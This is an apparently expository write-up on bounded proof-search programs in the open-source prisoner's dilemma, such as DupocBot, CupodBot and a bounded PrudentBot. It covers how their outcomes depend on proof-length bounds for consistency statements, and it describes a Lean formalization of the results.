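| at least n^ε | a broad class of arithmetical theories |
| at least a constant times n/(log n)² | such theories, with the naming rule |
| at most a polynomial in n | PA, set theory, and theories with finitely many axioms that can encode finite sequences |
| at most a constant times n | theories with finitely many axioms that can encode finite sequences, with the naming rule |

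### Why the constant matters

A program that stops after k characters may find a proof of n characters but miss one of 2n, a difference that doesn't matter for most purposes in logic. If an opponent's move depends on a failed search of budget k, the program needs a proof of roughly Con_S(k) that is at most k characters long.

Answering this requires an upper bound below n or a lower bound above n. An upper bound of c·n with c above 1 is not enough. For a program with budget k, it guarantees only a proof of c·k characters, which is too long for the program to find, and a shorter one may or may not exist. If n = 10¹² and constant factors are ignored, the better lower bound excludes proofs of fewer than about 600 million characters, while an upper bound of n², for example, would allow proofs of 10²⁴. The budget of 10¹² lies between these two lengths.

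The AntiBot argument can only prove a lower bound smaller than n on the length of a proof of Con_S(n). The contradiction in step 2 includes the whole proof that AntiBot found, so it is always longer than k.

The linear upper bound doesn't apply to PA or S either, because both have infinitely many axioms, one for each use of induction. The answer may also depend on how one measures proof length. In S a proof is a tree, and its length includes every formula at every node. A different convention could change the constant, possibly moving it from one side of 1 to the other. The bounded consistency problem, as Duclaux and colleagues call it, is whether S proves Con_S(n) in about n characters. To their knowledge, it is open.

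### DupocBot against CupodTrollBot

CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot:

```
CupodTrollBot(k)(X):
    if S proves "X is CupodBot(k)" in at most k characters: return D
    else: return C
```

Here "is" means that the two programs are literally the same. If X is DupocBot(k), the sentence is false, so S has no proof of it. CupodTrollBot's search therefore fails, and it cooperates. DupocBot(k) should then be able to cooperate too, but it needs a proof of at most k characters that CupodTrollBot cooperates. CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search fails.

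Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof that a bounded search fails would nearly solve the bounded consistency problem. If S could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k characters, one more step would turn that proof into a proof that DupocBot(k) is CupodBot(k). CupodTrollBot would find the new proof and defect. So adding a few lines to a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates gives a proof that S has no such contradiction. Specifically, if DupocBot's search succeeds, S proves Con_S(k − a) in at most k + b characters, where a grows like log k and b like (log k)².

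The converse also holds, by the same reasoning that linked FairBot's defection against DefectBot to Con(PA). S has a short proof that DupocBot(k) is not CupodBot(k). If CupodTrollBot found a proof that DupocBot(k) is CupodBot(k), combining the two proofs would give a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k. A proof of Con_S(n), for n slightly larger than k, therefore yields a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates. Apart from these small differences, DupocBot is searching for a proof of Con_S(k).

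For large k, two outcomes are possible, and nobody knows which one occurs. If the proof fits within the budget, both programs cooperate and get 2 each. If it does not, DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

The difficulty comes from the way CupodTrollBot makes its decision. A program that compared the two texts directly would make the same moves, and DupocBot could prove its cooperation in a few lines. It also comes from the equal budgets. Suppose DupocBot's budget is K and CupodTrollBot's is still k:

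| DupocBot's budget K | Outcome for large k |
|---|---|
| well below k^ε | DupocBot defects, CupodTrollBot cooperates |
| close to k | open |
| above a suitable polynomial in k | both cooperate |

The first row follows from Friedman's lower bound and the last from Pudlák's upper bound. The programs never reach mutual cooperation when their searches are unlimited, because PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable. A DupocBot with a large finite budget can therefore cooperate where FairBot cannot.

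Similar matches are open for the same reason. One is against DBot, which simulates its opponent against DefectBot and plays the opposite of the move it sees. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot has to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program against its own copy. The other nine depend on questions of this kind. For their tables, they assume as an explicit convention that the proofs do not fit within the search bound, and they repeat the calculations on the opposite assumption.

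The match between CupodBot(k) and CIMCIC(k), an open problem from 2022, is one of the nine. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed it to three outcomes. If CIMCIC finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, but CupodBot finds a proof that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither search succeeds, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. A proof found by either program would again yield a proof of roughly Con_S(k) in about k characters.

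### DupocBot against CupodBot

DupocBot(k) against CupodBot(k), which Critch and colleagues also listed as an open problem, looks like another case of this kind. In the unlimited version, FairBot defects and R cooperates, because PA cannot prove that either search fails. When the searches are bounded, a proof that one of them fails might be short enough to fit within the budget.

Duclaux and colleagues settle the question for S without estimating the length of any proof. They use the fact that S treats the two moves alike. Its only axiom about the constants C and D is that one is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which, and S includes the axiom in both orders. Exchanging C and D in every line of a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length.

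Exchanging C and D in DupocBot's code, including the sentence it searches for, turns it into CupodBot. The match then goes as follows:

1. DupocBot(k) searches for a proof of "CupodBot(k) plays C against DupocBot(k)".
2. Exchanging the moves turns this sentence into "DupocBot(k) plays D against CupodBot(k)", for which CupodBot(k) searches.
3. S therefore proves both sentences within k characters or neither.
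4. If it proved both, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. This is impossible, because DupocBot is unexploitable.
5. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

This holds for every k, while most results about these programs hold only for k above an unknown threshold. It also gives a second example of a certificate that does not fit in k characters, since CupodBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k) but S has no proof of this that short.

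The same argument shows that any program in their framework plays the opposite move to its mirror image when the two meet. CIMCIC is unexploitable too, so CIMCIC(k) defects against its mirror image, which cooperates.

#### What the argument needs from the proof system

Step 2 requires care with names because a sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by its Gödel number, and exchanging C and D leaves an ordinary numeral unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give a program and its mirror image the same number, the smaller of their two Gödel numbers. Each program's name combines that number with the constants C and D, whose order distinguishes the two programs. Exchanging the constants then turns a name for DupocBot(k) into a name for CupodBot(k).

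In a version of PA that writes C as 0 and D as 1, a proof and its mirror image could differ in length, so for some k one search might succeed while the other fails. If only DupocBot's search succeeded, both programs would cooperate, and if only CupodBot's did, both would defect. Critch and colleagues allow any extension of PA that meets certain efficiency conditions, so the 2022 problem is settled for S but not for every system they allow.

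The result also requires equal budgets. Suppose DupocBot's budget K is far larger than 100ᵏ, where k is CupodBot's budget. CupodBot defects only if it can prove in k characters that DupocBot's much longer search fails. Such a proof would yield a proof of roughly Con_S(K) far shorter than Friedman's lower bound allows, so for large k CupodBot finds none and cooperates. DupocBot can then prove that CupodBot cooperates by checking every string CupodBot tried, so it cooperates too. If CupodBot has the far larger budget, a symmetric argument shows that both defect. Duclaux and colleagues give only the result for equal budgets, but the results for these unequal budgets follow from the lower bound.

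### What Lean checks

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong by hand, as the example of DIMCID showed, so Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to check their results. The 159,000 lines of code contain about 11,000 theorems and lemmas and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code.

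The proofs' validity doesn't depend on who wrote them, because Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step and rejects incorrect proofs. The formalization adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones and contains no unfinished proofs.

The kernel cannot check whether the definitions describe the intended programs, so a reader has to judge that. Most of the 159,000 lines do not matter for this judgment, because the meaning of the results depends on ten definitions, including those of the theory S, the length of a proof, the sentence □ₖφ and the procedure that determines a program's move. The work also relies on Foundation, the library of formalized logic by Saitou and Noguchi.

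For each of the nine open pairings, the Lean theorems state the outcome both when the proof in question fits within the budget and when it doesn't.

### PrudentBot with one budget

In 2014 Barasz and colleagues claimed that all their results have bounded versions. Critch and colleagues doubted this in 2022 and posed a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. This bot should cooperate if it can make both of PrudentBot's checks with proofs of at most k characters.

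Duclaux and colleagues report that this program "exists" and include it in their library. Writing it down was never the difficulty, though. The question is whether it still behaves like PrudentBot. Their results, with the bounded program's own move first, are:

| Opponent | If the certificate does not fit | If it fits |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| DupocBot | D, D | C, C |
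| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| its own copy | D, D | C, C |

The bounded PrudentBot is unexploitable and defects against CooperateBot, as it should. It is not known whether it cooperates with anything like itself. A copy passes the second check only if some proof of at most k characters shows that it defects against DefectBot. The copy defects there because a search of budget k fails, so the check again requires a proof of about Con_S(k) in about k characters. With both checks in the same system and under the same budget, this program is a bounded SingleBot. The unlimited SingleBot defects against its copy, but the bounded one might not.

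### Can a larger budget replace PA+1?

The 2014 PrudentBot made its second check in PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget." This describes their library, where every program searches S with the same budget k. They do not analyse a program with a larger budget for its second check, but its behaviour against a copy follows from the bounded Löb theorem. Let m(k) be a budget much larger than k:

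```
TwoBudgetBot(k)(X):
    if PA proves "X(TwoBudgetBot(k)) = C" in at most k characters
       and PA proves "X(DefectBot) = D" in at most m(k) characters: return C
    else: return D
```

When two copies meet, the second check requires a proof that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy's move in that game depends on a search of budget k for a proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can show that the second check succeeds by considering both possible results of this search:

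- If the search fails, the copy defects against DefectBot. A proof that goes through every string of up to k characters establishes this, and m(k) is large enough to allow it.
- If the search succeeds, PA has a proof that DefectBot cooperates. It also has a short proof that DefectBot defects, so it has a contradiction only slightly longer than k. It then proves every sentence within m(k) characters, including the sentence that the copy defects.

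The second case never arises, but PA doesn't have to rule it out, because the check succeeds either way. PA can therefore prove, for all large k at once, that the second check succeeds. Only the first check remains, and it is the one DupocBot makes, so the bounded Löb theorem gives mutual cooperation for all large k. The program also cooperates with DupocBot(k), and it still defects against CooperateBot, because the search cannot find a proof of a falsehood, however large its budget.

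With a single budget, the argument fails in the first case because the proof that checks every string is longer than k characters.

So a larger budget can replace PA+1 here. If m(k) has to be large enough for a proof that checks every string, it is more than 100ᵏ, and the program must calculate it from k, because writing out its digits would take more than k characters. Pudlák's short proofs of consistency suggest that a polynomial in k would be enough, provided that PA can verify his construction for all k at once.

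A bounded program can also keep PA+1 for its second check. Pudlák points out that a theory that proves Con(PA) can prove each finite statement by substituting n, so the proof has only about log n characters. For large k this proof fits into a budget of k, and PA can prove that it does. The bounded Löb theorem then applies as before. The 2014 claim therefore appears to be right about PrudentBot, as long as its second check uses either PA+1 or a larger budget.

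Proofs that an opponent defects are much shorter in PA+1 than in PA when the opponent has a large budget of its own. If n is far above k, a proof that DupocBot(n) defects against DefectBot takes at least n^ε characters in PA but about log n in PA+1. A check with budget m can therefore handle opponents whose budgets are at most some power of m in PA, and exponential in m in PA+1.

An opponent's search is harder to certify when the opponent itself searches PA+1. If the search is unlimited, certifying it takes PA+2. If the search has budget n, PA can still certify it by checking all the strings, but a shorter proof would have to establish that PA+1 has no contradiction of up to about n characters. Pudlák conjectures that the lengths of PA's proofs of these statements exceed every polynomial in n. Proving such conjectures would be very hard, since they imply that P ≠ NP.

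Even with an exponential budget, the argument for TwoBudgetBot fails against opponents that search PA+1. If such an opponent found a proof that DefectBot cooperates, PA+1 would be inconsistent, but PA might still be consistent. It would not follow that PA proves every sentence, so the second case of the argument no longer works. PA cannot prove for all n that the check succeeds, because PA+1 would then prove its own consistency. A larger budget therefore cannot always replace a stronger theory against these opponents.

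When a theory proves that a stronger theory has no short proof of a contradiction, the length of that proof depends on how much stronger the second theory is. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) adds to PA a "slow" consistency axiom, which is weaker than Con(PA) but still not provable in PA. It shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs that the resulting theory has no proof of a contradiction with up to n characters.

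A program that searches a theory weaker than PA may have this difficulty even with PA. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic who accepts only such a theory and wants to know whether searching for a contradiction in PA is pointless. If similar conjectures about weak theories are true, any proof the sceptic accepts rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof.
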